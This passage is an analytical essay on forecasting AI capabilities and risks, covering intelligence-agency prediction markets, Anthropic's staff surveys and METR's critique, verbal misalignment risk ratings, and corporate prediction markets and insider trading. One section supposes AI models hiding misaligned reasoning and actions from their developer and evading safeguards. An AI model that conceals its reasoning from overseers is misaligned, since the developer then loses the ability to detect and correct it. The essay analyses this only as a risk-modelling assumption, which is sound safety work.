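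Comparing this market with ordinary intelligence reports is hard because the reports mostly express probabilities in words. The official standard for "likely" covers 55% to 80%. Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered criticism of their attempt at the comparison in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*. They had drawn 99 questions from 41 reports, posted them on the market and asked five experienced analysts to read the reports and infer the probability implied for each question. On average, the market's forecasts were 30 percentage points away from the outcome, compared with 42 points for the forecasts inferred from the reports.

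This result is better evidence that verbal forecasts are hard to use than that the market outperformed good analysts. The readers often disagreed about what the reports meant. At least two of them read the report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their estimates were at least 50 percentage points apart. Mandel showed that the readers' inferences also correlated with their own opinions, at 0.52. The forecasts that the readers made before opening the reports were about as accurate as the market's. The market was also poorly calibrated on these questions. Of 15 events with market probabilities between 60% and 80%, only four happened.

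Seth Goldstein and colleagues compared the analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasters had no access to secrets, on 139 questions. The project's best pooled forecast had an error score of 0.15, about a third lower than the market's 0.23. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by the consultancy Arb Research, attributes part of this gap to the way the project combined its forecasts. When the project's forecasters traded in a market instead, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. The pool also included many people who were not superforecasters, although people often cite a figure of around 30% as proof that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts.

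Most of the advantage therefore seems to have come from pooling. It is still surprising that classified information gave the analysts no visible lead. They may have had little secret evidence on questions that the public could also answer, or their market prices may not have reflected the evidence they had. An AI developer's inside information could still be useful, because its staff see test results and incident logs for events inside the company.

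The market closed because no office wanted to run it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for the whole intelligence community, took responsibility for it and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA decided that its job was to do research, not to run a finished system, and the funding ran out in 2020.

### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

Britain instead built a poll, Cosmic Bazaar, which opened in April 2020. Within a year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made over 10,000 forecasts, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). About 200 took part regularly each month, with 30 to 40 questions open at any time. They could use only public information, and their only reward was a place in the accuracy rankings. An organiser of a staff poll might expect a similar participation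 rate, with perhaps one in six or seven of those who join still forecasting in a typical month.

Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022), in *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, present Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. They praise its wide use, the range of departments taking part and the anonymity of its forecasters, which should make it easier for junior staff to disagree with senior ones. But they give no accuracy scores for Cosmic Bazaar, and base their case on participation and the record of polls elsewhere.

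The American successor began outside government as Georgetown University's Foretell platform. It became INFER in 2022, under the University of Maryland and the software company Cultivate Labs, and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its first topics were AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and the effects of climate change, and its organisers intended the results to help officials write science and technology policy. Ciocca and colleagues describe plans for two further platforms for government staff, which would have let insiders and the public forecast the same events.

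INFER (2023) announced a comparison of that kind with Cosmic Bazaar. Each platform would post identical questions on AI, biofuels and the future of the internet, and the two teams would look for trends, disagreements and early warnings. If the two crowds disagreed, policy staff could usefully ask what one group had noticed, but they would need far more questions to tell which crowd was better. On INFER's leaderboard for the project, which closed in January 2024, the top forecaster had answered six questions and the one in tenth place had answered one.

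In August 2024 Britain's Cabinet Office published a notice seeking a supplier of crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment" (Cabinet Office, 2024).

### Effects on decisions

There is very little evidence that any of these forecasts changed a decision. One official told Samotin and colleagues that analysts had cited the US classified market in only 10 to 20 finished reports during its existence. None of the 25 people they interviewed knew of any attempt to put the tournament's poll forecasts into a finished report. INFER's 2023 announcement refers to a positive effect on policy but doesn't name a policy that changed.

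Samotin and colleagues interviewed people with experience or knowledge of the programmes and asked what new forecasting initiatives would need in order to become permanent. They sorted the answers by the obstacle each one implied.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Analysts had no career incentive, and no office was responsible | 60% |
| Decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
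| People did not know how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| The systems were hard to use | 8% |
| People did not trust methods they could not follow | 8% |

These are opinions from people the researchers mostly found through their own contacts, so the exact shares mean little. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* shares an author with this study and appears to draw on the same interviews, so its similar conclusions are not independent support. Still, the answers suggest that better software or formulas would not have saved the market. One analyst said, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." Others thought middle managers disliked a system that ignored rank and kept a record of mistakes.

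Another interviewee argued that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, by a former British Treasury adviser, argues more broadly that forecasters are not focused on "how the world actually works". An AI developer can meet the first objection by deciding in advance how a forecast will affect a decision. If managers agree to postpone a release when the forecast passes 5%, the difference between 2% and 8% matters, but staff who know the threshold then have a reason to push the forecast above or below it.

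Interviewees who saw a lack of interest most often advised finding a senior official who would ask to see the forecasts. A rule could have a similar effect. About 60% of interviewees thought analysts should have to mention the crowd's forecast in their reports and explain any disagreement with it, while a few feared this would become a formality. An AI developer could try the rule on a small scale by asking whoever approves a release to write down the staff forecast, their own probability and the reason for any large difference between the two. After a year or two, the company would have a record of how often the forecast changed a decision, something none of the government programmes has published.

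## Staff surveys inside AI developers

Anthropic has published a case in which staff estimates did inform a decision about AI risk. In February 2026 the company had to judge whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. The system card, the safety document that accompanies the model, states that if the model could do this, Anthropic would have to identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing goals the company did not intend, and explain how it had dealt with them.

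In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff because automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. The model scored 0.613 on one set of research tasks, where only a score below 0.6 would have shown that it fell short. On a second set, it scored at or near the maximum on most tasks.

### Sixteen staff and one question

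The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff were asked to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Eleven of the 16 people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

Anthropic then asked those five participants by direct message what they had meant. It concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In the *Risk Report*, the company wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold, and rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low".

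METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the survey with access to the questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a No. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

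### What the answers could not show

Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 49% had to tick the same box. METR considered this a significant flaw, because the answers were compatible with any level of risk from 0% to 50%. Counting how many people are above 50% can even rank two groups the wrong way round:

| Beliefs of 16 staff | Number above 50% | Mean probability |
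|---|---|---|
| All 16 believe 40% | 0 | 40% |
| 15 believe 1% and one believes 60% | 1 | 4.7% |

The first group would produce the more reassuring headline, although its average estimate is more than eight times as high.

A 50% cut-off also has little bearing on whether the company should take precautions. If wrongly dismissing the risk would be 50 times as bad as taking unnecessary precautions, the company should take precautions whenever the chance is above about 2%. A survey whose lowest option ends at 50% can't show whether the chance is that high.

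The survey's wording may have encouraged low answers. Its title named the threshold, and its introduction described it as one of the "main inputs on ruling out or in" the corresponding safety level. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR treated the framing as a minor issue, and nobody has measured how much it changed the answers.

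Following up only on the worrying answers creates a bias even if nobody feels any pressure. Suppose five of the 20 people in a survey believe that the chance is above 50%, but one in five people in each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Four of the believers and three of the other 15 then say "likely", so seven people give a worrying answer. If the organiser talks only to those seven, the three mistaken ones correct themselves and the count falls to four, which is one too low because the believer who mistakenly said "unlikely" has no chance to correct the answer. Talking to everybody would have produced the right count of five.

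Pressure could add to this, since employees may find an alarming answer harder to defend in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic pressed the five strongly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, saw clear potential for groupthink and social pressure in a survey where only 11 of 16 respondents initially gave the reassuring answer.

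Sixteen people are also too few to show what the rest of the staff think. If the 15 who answered were a random sample and none put the chance above 50%, up to 18% of all staff might still do so, at a 95% confidence level. With 100 such answers, the limit would be 3%. Anthropic tried to make the sample representative by including people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. But colleagues share evidence, and if their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the 16 would be about as informative as three independent forecasters. Larger surveys are practical, as between February and April 2026 METR surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools.

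METR objected to the reasoning as well as the survey. It argued that even if Opus 4.6 could not replace a researcher, AI might greatly speed up AI development by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while humans chose the direction. An accurate answer to the survey question would therefore not have ruled out this risk.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, so the criticism is more notable than the agreement.

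In April, METR could take reassurance from the model's months of public use, but Anthropic did not have that evidence before release. A staff survey is most useful at that stage, when the company has to decide whether to release the model and has little outside evidence.

### Whether staff can judge what AI does for them

METR also doubted that staff could give calibrated answers about AI's effect on their own work, citing its randomised trial of software developers from early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and were allowed to use AI tools on some tasks but not others. They expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%, but the tasks on which AI was allowed took 19% longer.

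The slowdown came from tools that are now far out of date. The more lasting finding is that people who had just done the work misjudged even the direction of the effect. Anthropic's survey asked staff for similar judgements, and they estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between jobs, but self-reports can't show how much.

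The key survey question was harder still, because staff had to imagine what the model could do after three months of future improvements. METR was especially sceptical of such estimates from people who had spent little time with the model. Some of the use that staff reported on also did not involve the final version.

Anthropic's staff could have been wrong in either direction. People who overestimate AI's help, as the developers did, might also overestimate how close it is to replacing a colleague, which would make the survey too alarming. The framing and the selective follow-up would make it too reassuring. Nobody can tell which error was larger without checking the answers against results.

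The staff's reasons were probably more useful than their votes, because the company can test each reported weakness directly. Staff said that Opus 4.6 could not manage an ambiguous week-long task by itself, lacked the organisational knowledge to set priorities, and was poor at revising its plans given new information.

### Three surveys in six months

Anthropic surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

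| Model | Staff surveyed | Answers about replacing a junior researcher | Role in the company's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18, mostly heavy users | Two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats; none thought it had crossed the threshold | Staff answers had to meet a stated rule |
| Opus 4.6 | 16, from a wider range of jobs | Five initially chose something other than "unlikely" | Main evidence |
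| Mythos Preview | 18 | One thought it was already a replacement; four gave it a 50% chance within three months | Supporting evidence |

Anthropic's stated rule for Opus 4.5 was to dismiss the possibility that the model could completely automate a junior researcher if fewer than half of the survey participants believed it could and their median estimate of its effect on productivity was below 3×. Eight of the 18 participants could therefore have believed in full automation without changing the conclusion. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or 2×, which met the rule, but the mean was 220%, or 3.2×, which would have failed it.

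For Mythos Preview, Anthropic published the first answers without holding follow-up conversations, which gives readers a more honest picture of the disagreement. The company suspected that the worrying numbers would have fallen after a clarifying dialogue, as they had for Opus 4.6. They may well have, but in the Opus 4.6 survey the company followed up only on answers that could go down.

The proportion of staff giving a worrying first answer barely changed, from 5 of 16 (31%) to 5 of 18 (28%), even though Mythos Preview had improved by more than the previous trend. Differences in wording or participants might explain this, as might chance. If the 16 staff in the February survey were a random sample, the proportion among all staff could plausibly have been from 11% to 59%, so a survey this small is a poor way to detect that a model has become more dangerous.

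By April the survey question also no longer matched the company's threshold, which was now a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Replacing one junior researcher had become a proxy for that. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on daily experience with the model, as judged by its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of its safety policy. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledges of this judgement that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible". The judgement may be well informed, but the company is no more able to score it than it was to score the survey.

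### Why words cannot be multiplied or scored

In August 2026, Anthropic published a second risk report with a more formal account of misalignment, which in broad terms means that a model acts in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the company splits the risk by type of misalignment and treats each type as a product of three factors:

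risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

This has the structure of a numerical forecast, but the ratings are words. For misalignment the company already knows about, the chance is "high", the harm is "low", and the share that safeguards would miss is "low". For unknown misalignment that affects a model across a wide range of situations, the chance is "very low", the harm has no rating, and the share that safeguards would miss is "somewhat low".

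Suppose "high" means 50% to 100% and "low" means 1% to 10%, with harm measured as a share of the worst outcome. The product of "high", "low" and "low" could then be anything from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, and no rule determines which word should describe the result. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that any strict definition separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

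Replacing the words with numbers would not be enough if the factors depended on one another. Many of Anthropic's ratings assume that its models are unlikely to be able to hide misaligned reasoning and actions from the company. Say there is a 5% chance that this assumption is wrong:

| | Chance of misalignment going unnoticed | Share of harm that safeguards miss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models cannot hide it (95% likely) | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
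| Models can hide it (5% likely) | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Average | 4.95% | 4.95% | 3.2% |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.25%, but the true average of the product is 3.2%, about 13 times as much, because the same failure makes both factors large at once. thezvi raises a version of this problem, arguing that if widespread misalignment has gone undetected, the company is unlikely to have mitigated it. Numbers would let Anthropic state each factor separately for the two cases, whereas combining "low" with "somewhat low" obscures whether the factors are related.

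Changes in verbal risk ratings are also hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the August assessment raised the misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic maintained that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but changed it to reflect uncertainty. Senior staff had argued on both sides. A probability can include this kind of doubt. Someone who is 90% confident that the risk is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 5%, should report 0.59%. Readers would then see how large the increase was and what caused it.

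The labels can be used inconsistently without anybody noticing. The February report describes the risk from automated research as "low" in one passage and "very low" in another. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a later system card, which had described alignment risk as "low" where the body had "very low". In August the company also raised its February rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", after discovering that it had overlooked a gap in its safeguards. The August change reflected a new judgement of the risk, but a reader who saw only the labels could not tell it from the correction of a wording error.

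Nobody can score a verbal forecast. Three people might all call an incident "very unlikely" while meaning 0.1%, 1% and 5%. If it happens, their log scores should be −6.9, −4.6 and −3.0, but the company can't tell which score belongs to whom. The forecasters also can't learn much from the outcome, because it never clearly proves "very unlikely" wrong.

The best argument for stating likelihoods in words is that numbers suggest more precision than the company has. In February Anthropic wrote that its staff had no consensus on the likelihood of a severe impact from automated research. Publishing a single figure would have hidden that disagreement, but so does publishing a single word. A list of 16 anonymous estimates ranging from 0.1% to 30% would have shown it.

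### A survey that could be checked

METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, a clearer description of how much participants had used the model, and either an option below 1% or a free choice of percentage. A developer could go further and ask a question that it will later be able to settle. For example:

*An outside panel will choose 20 tasks that entry-level researchers here completed last year. By 31 March 2027, will Model X complete at least 16 of them to a standard that the panel accepts, without knowing whether a person or the model did the work? Give a probability from 0% to 100%. You may use decimals.*

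Spending the three months building the scaffolding and then running the test would be expensive for the developer. But the original question was about what the model could become with that effort, so it can't be answered without it. Twenty tasks can't represent a whole job, so the panel should include the kind of week-long, ambiguous work that staff identified as the models' main weakness.

The rest of the redesign follows from what went wrong in February:

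| | February 2026 survey | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Named the safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out | Describes only the model and the task |
| Lowest answer | Below 50% | Any percentage, including 0.1% |
| Misunderstandings | Clarified afterwards | Tested beforehand with two sample cases |
| Follow-up | Five people with worrying answers | Everyone, with the same questions |
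| Missing answer | Counted as a No | Reported as missing |
| Published result | One sentence about the whole group | All first and revised estimates, without names |

Staff should give their first estimate in private, then revise it after reading one another's anonymous reasons. Publishing both rounds would let readers see whether people changed their estimates because of new evidence or to match the majority. In a group of 16, colleagues may still guess who wrote what, so an outside organisation could collect the answers and withhold the names from management.

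Before the survey, managers should set the formula for pooling staff's answers and the pooled probability that would trigger further precautions. With the costs assumed earlier, that probability would be 2%, and staff would not need to know it when they answered.

The survey should also include companion questions that settle within a few weeks. One candidate is based on CoBench, an internal test in the August report. thezvi describes it as measuring how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic's best model scored 62.8%, and the company believes a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Staff could forecast whether the next model will exceed 70%, whether it will finish a particular week-long project without help, or how many errors reviewers will find in its work. The people who run the tests should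 not take part.

About 20 such questions would be enough to expose a large bias. Suppose staff give each of 20 unrelated events a 10% chance. If they are right, two should happen on average, and the chance of five or more is only 4%. If the real chance of each event is 30%, the chance of five or more is about 76%. If five or more did happen, the company would have good reason to distrust a 10% answer to the main question too. A threefold error at 1% would be much harder to detect, because even 100 questions would produce only about three events instead of one.

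## Internal markets on AI at Google and Anthropic, and the problem of secrecy

An internal market can collect and score staff forecasts all year, whereas a survey collects them once. At least two AI developers, Google and Anthropic, have run one. Google's is better documented because Dan Schwarz, the engineer who started the company's second market, described it in Asterisk after leaving. Schwarz advocates such markets, but much of his account is about his own failures.

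Schwarz launched the market, Gleangen, in April 2020, a month after the pandemic sent Google's staff home. By late 2022 about 15,000 employees, or 8%, had placed a bet, ten times as many as had used Prophit. More than 1,000 people traded each month, which made Gleangen busier at the time than the public platforms Metaculus and Manifold. The first questions asked when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive. Several times, traders gave a high probability to a new pandemic policy long before management introduced it.

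Although Gleangen was popular, it was not useful to managers. In 18 months, Schwarz wrote and settled over a thousand markets about Google's business while doing another job. In the same period, Schwarz also ran trials with divisions ranging from smart-home devices to quantum computing. Most managers were friendly, but few would commit staff or money.

Gleangen's most telling failure was in data-centre planning. Google used forecasts to decide how much computing equipment, power and land to buy, and an overestimate could waste hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers in charge accepted that Gleangen would make the forecasts more accurate. But hundreds of people worked with those forecasts, and managers earned credit for making the process transparent and easy to adjust. The process also helped settle which parts of the business got scarce capacity. Managers would have gained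 little from more accurate forecasts, and using them might have upset these arrangements.

### Forecasting safety at Waymo

Schwarz had already tried to start a market at Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent. Among company markets with a published history, this one came closest to forecasting AI incidents. Waymo measured safety with real driving, simulations and models, but its divisions had different levels of access to the data and defined the measures differently. Schwarz was modelling the chance of a collision during a particular manoeuvre. Engineers disagreed widely about how much their projects would reduce that chance, which the company needed to know to prioritise them. Schwarz built a prototype market on the safety measures and showed the forecasts to every senior manager who agreed to meet.

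One vice-president said the forecasts would help communicate the safety figures across the company, which his division was trying to restrict. Waymo had become more protective of information since 2017, when it sued Uber over technology that a former engineer had allegedly stolen. No manager backed the market, and Schwarz moved back to Google within a year.

The restrictions would have weakened the market even if managers had tolerated it. An engineer who can't see last quarter's collision figures has no base rate for a forecast and can't check the result afterwards. Any Google employee could look up the number of Gmail users, so Prophit's traders had a base rate and could check the result.

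Schwarz thinks a company-wide market might have helped Waymo meet one of its targets. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page challenged the project to provide 1,000 driverless rides a week within a year, and five years later it was providing 50 to 200. A falling price could have led an executive to ask what was wrong. However, traders in Google's first market were far too optimistic about project deadlines, so the price might not have fallen in time.

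### The 2022 contest on language models

By early 2022, Schwarz believed that large language models were the most important challenge Google faced. He organised a forecasting contest with the leaders of the team behind LaMDA, Google's main language model at the time, and obtained a budget for prizes. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives scrambled to respond. Employees who worked on language models or had used LaMDA were much less surprised than management. Some employees therefore already had relevant knowledge, but the contest's questions had not drawn it out in a form that executives could use.

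| What the contest asked | What executives would have wanted to know |
|---|---|
| Will Google add language models to Gmail by spring 2023? | Will Microsoft add them to Outlook by spring 2023? |
| How many parameters (a measure of size) will the next LaMDA have? | How many will OpenAI's next GPT model have? |

Google would decide the answers to the questions on the left. An executive who wants to know whether Gmail will get a language model can ask the head of Gmail, or order it to happen, but can't do either at Microsoft. Forecasts about a rival also don't embarrass anyone inside the company.

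A question about the company's own progress can still be useful if it is tied to a decision. Prophit's low price on the overdue executive hire prompted action because the hire was already a quarterly goal and the people who saw the price had the power to act on it. A price of 40% on language models in Gmail would not have given managers a reason to take any particular action. The story of the hire is a single anecdote from Bo Cowgill, who helped build Prophit, but it is the only published example of a Google market changing what managers did.

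Schwarz concludes that a company can forecast its competitors much more easily than itself. But nobody has shown that Google's staff would have forecast OpenAI's plans well, and someone would have had to think of asking about a chatbot before it existed. A developer that asks only about rivals might learn that another company is about to release a dangerous capability, but it won't learn that its own security logs are incomplete.

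### Anthropic's internal market

In June 2024 Keri Warr, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, gave a talk at Manifest, a forecasting conference, about building the company's internal prediction market. The conference programme lists three principles behind the market: simplicity, a focus on decision-makers, and a balance between collaboration and competition. An attendee's notes from the conference (kb.iter.ca, 2024) include a warning that too much gamification of internal markets can distract people from important work. The warning is unattributed, so it may not be Warr's.

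Anthropic appears to have published nothing about the market since then. There are no public figures on how many people trade or how accurate the prices are, and no public example of the market changing a decision. Even if employees traded on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace a junior researcher, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff survey to judge this.

### Why companies abandon their markets

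In October 2021, the forecasters Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland advised Upstart, an AI lending company, not to adopt an internal prediction market. Their *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* lists more than 25 well-known organisations that had tried one, including Boeing, Microsoft and Siemens. Most used theirs only briefly. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended with its academic partnership, and Google's first market ended after its main advocates had left. The three forecasters were much more confident that companies drop these markets than they were about why.

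One possible reason is the cost of staff time. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, their time costs the company $1,000 to $40,000. A market that costs $10,000 and has a one in twenty chance of changing a decision pays for itself only if the new decision is better by at least $200,000 on average. A forecast that stopped the release of a dangerous model could easily be worth that much, but a forecast that a project will be late may be worth nothing if managers would have done the same thing anyway. Yagudin and colleagues add that a company might not notice if its decisions became 20% better, and might drop the market after the trial.

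Markets can also damage working relationships. Many traders lose, some start to hope a colleague's project will fail, and managers turn out to be worse at planning than they had seemed. The report quotes Robin Hanson's view that people who volunteer to run a hiring committee often want a candidate who suits their own faction, and would not welcome a market on which candidate would be best for the company.

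The three forecasters weighed these reasons differently. Sempere argued that if prediction markets were as good as advertised, companies such as Google and Microsoft would already be using them. He suspected that high costs and poor performance held companies back more than office politics did. Yagudin doubted that good management techniques spread so reliably, and was open to small markets where engineers would forecast how long tasks would take. Lifland preferred to start with anonymous rounds of estimates and add a small market if those went well. Sempere's argument looks weaker in hindsight, because Google had already been running Gleangen for 18 months, though Schwarz did not publish an article about it until that December.

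Cowgill instead thinks Prophit failed because its team never sold it to decision-makers. According to Asterisk, the team pursued users and publicity because Google chose its public products on that basis, and planned to open Prophit to everyone. US gambling law was the main obstacle. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo jointly asked the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, to legalise prediction markets, but the 2008 financial crisis had turned politicians against deregulation. Prophit's last markets paid out in 2011. Cowgill now thinks the team should have treated the internal version as a product in its own right and sold it like business software, with consulting for each client.

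The data-centre episode fits Cowgill's explanation better than Sempere's. Accuracy was worth a great deal to Google there, and most managers expected Gleangen to improve it, but they had no personal reason to adopt the market. Schwarz says he should have studied their needs as a supplier would. But consulting for every client would add to the expense of running a market, which Sempere had already objected to. Anthropic's market could help show which explanation is right, because its builder aimed it at decision-makers from the start, but only if the company publishes what happened.

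### How a price gives away a secret

The Waymo vice-president had a reasonable concern. If everyone at an AI developer can see a market on whether the next model will be released by March, and the price falls from 80% to 20% in an afternoon, they can all infer that somebody has probably had bad news. Competitors could infer the same from a leaked screenshot. The wording of a question can reveal even more. For example, posting "Will we delay the model because of the failed security test?" discloses the failed test before anyone trades.

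A public market partly exposed a secret in this way in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, was privately collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. On 20 May, a Manifold user opened markets on whether another well-known statement about AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July. Traders quickly cut the May price from 50% to 10%, but people who knew about the CAIS statement began to buy.

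CAIS asked the user to delete the market because it needed time to prepare for the press. Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and the user's attempts to hide the market and some of its comments only made other traders more suspicious. Several outsiders worked out that a statement was coming before CAIS released it on 30 May. The launch still received wide coverage, but Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, argued that better forecasts of the statement were not worth the risk of a rushed announcement.

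The price was also a poor guide to what the insiders knew. A few of them agreed not to push it above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. Outsiders could see that something was going on, but the probability stayed much too low. Employees who knew about a failed test could likewise trade slowly in an internal market to make more money.

### Staff who trade outside

Public prediction markets can pay employees far more for confidential information than any internal market does. On 27 May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* alleges that the engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket over seven weeks in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading* reports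 that the bets were on which celebrities would rank among the year's most searched people. Google had not yet published the list. Prophit's prize fund was $10,000 a quarter, less than 1% of the engineer's alleged profit.

The engineer allegedly found the rankings with an internal tool that carried a "Google Confidential" banner. Broadband Breakfast's *Google Employee Accused of Insider Trading on Polymarket* quotes a statement in which Google said that the tool was available to all employees and that the bets were a serious breach of its policies. An internal market creates a similar temptation, because its prices are confidential information that many employees can see. If the internal price implies a 90% chance of a release by March and the Polymarket price implies 50%, an employee who trusts the internal price can pay 50 cents for a contract they value at about 90 cents.

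The CFTC has brought a parallel civil case. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) explains that the CFTC treats the contracts as swaps, a type of financial contract it regulates. The agency accuses the engineer of misusing information he had a duty to Google to keep confidential. In September, his lawyers asked the court to dismiss the criminal charges. They did not outright deny that he had used internal information, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). They argued that the bets were ordinary gambling, that the United States had no authority over a foreigner trading on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google. If the court accepts the first argument, companies may have to rely more on their own rules.

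OpenAI has already enforced its rules by dismissing an employee for using confidential information on outside markets such as Polymarket, according to another Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. There may be more such cases. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading* reports that Unusual Whales, a data company, flagged 77 bets on OpenAI events since March 2023 as possible insider trades. It looked at signs such as account age and bet size, which can't distinguish an insider from a lucky newcomer. The Information found four Polymarket accounts that together made over $13,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025.

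OpenAI bars only prediction-market trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, whereas the gun maker Smith & Wesson bans any position connected to the company (Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* compares several such policies). OpenAI's rule lets staff bet on public information, but someone then has to establish what each trader knew. A complete ban on bets about the company is probably better for an AI developer, because a researcher can rarely tell how much of a hunch about a release date came from the news and how much from work. Intelligize pointed out before Anthropic's flotation that rules on selling company shares would not stop an employee from betting on the timing of a model release on Kalshi, another large public market.

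Enforcement is becoming easier. *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets* (Parisi, 2026) reports that Kalshi will make users name their employer before they place some sensitive bets, and will block trades based on their answers. Kalshi has also announced a service that lets employers monitor their staff's bets. Neither measure would catch an employee who passes confidential information to a friend.

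### Incident markets run by outsiders

Samuel Albanie of Google DeepMind has called for prediction markets on AI incidents to be run by someone outside the labs. The organiser could ask the same question about every developer and appoint a judge who works for none of them, and no vice-president at a lab could restrict who saw the prices.

These markets might also inform the public. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* argues that they would help policymakers and citizens follow what is happening inside AI labs by combining public information with what insiders know. It suggests subsidising the most important markets, but concedes that some leaks would be dangerous and that people may behave worse if they expect information to get out.

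The Google case makes it harder to count on insiders. An employee who bets on a breach that the company hasn't announced would be doing roughly what prosecutors accuse the engineer of. Suspected insiders can also drive other traders away. Yagudin and colleagues repeat a trader's story about a market on who would win the first season of the TV show *Survivor*. The market disappeared after the show's production crew found out about it. This is less of a problem in a subsidised internal market, where traders expect colleagues to have inside information.

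Without insiders, an outside market could still pool public evidence such as published safety tests and past incidents. To include what insiders know, the organiser would need the developers' permission to question their staff. It could pay those staff a flat fee, so that the payment gives them no reason to manipulate outcomes, and publish one pooled forecast for each company after a delay. Developers would probably agree only if the delay were long enough to protect their release plans, but a delay that long would make the forecasts less useful as warnings.

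### What limits on access cost

A developer that keeps its market internal still has to decide which employees may use it. On Gleangen, 8% of staff had ever placed a bet and about 0.5% traded in a given month. The table applies these rates to three groups at an imaginary company.

| Who may trade | People eligible | Ever place a bet | Trade in a typical month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 5,000 | 400 | 27 |
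| Research staff | 500 | 40 | 3 |
| Staff with access to one confidential safety test | 40 | 3 | 0.2 |

With 40 people eligible, the market would have one active trader about every five months. Those rates come from an open invitation, and personal invitations can get a much larger share of people to trade. At Koch Industries, 57 of the 58 hand-picked employees traded. A company can therefore keep a small, restricted group active by choosing its members and asking each one to take part. But people who have all read the same safety test will tend to share its errors.

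The restriction also excludes people who have other evidence. An engineer who has noticed a gap in the security logs may not have permission to see the safety test. If the company lets this engineer trade, the price will reveal something about the test results to them, but if it doesn't, the price won't reflect the gap in the logs.

A poll can avoid this dilemma because people can give a probability without seeing anyone else's. All staff could submit forecasts, but only the managers who approve the release would see the pooled result. The company could publish everyone's scores once the decision was public. Staff would get less feedback while a question was open, and some might lose interest. The questions would also need neutral wording, and the company could ask the same ones about every model, such as whether its release will slip by more than a month, so that asking one would not reveal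 that something had gone wrong.

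## Calibration of forecasts about AI

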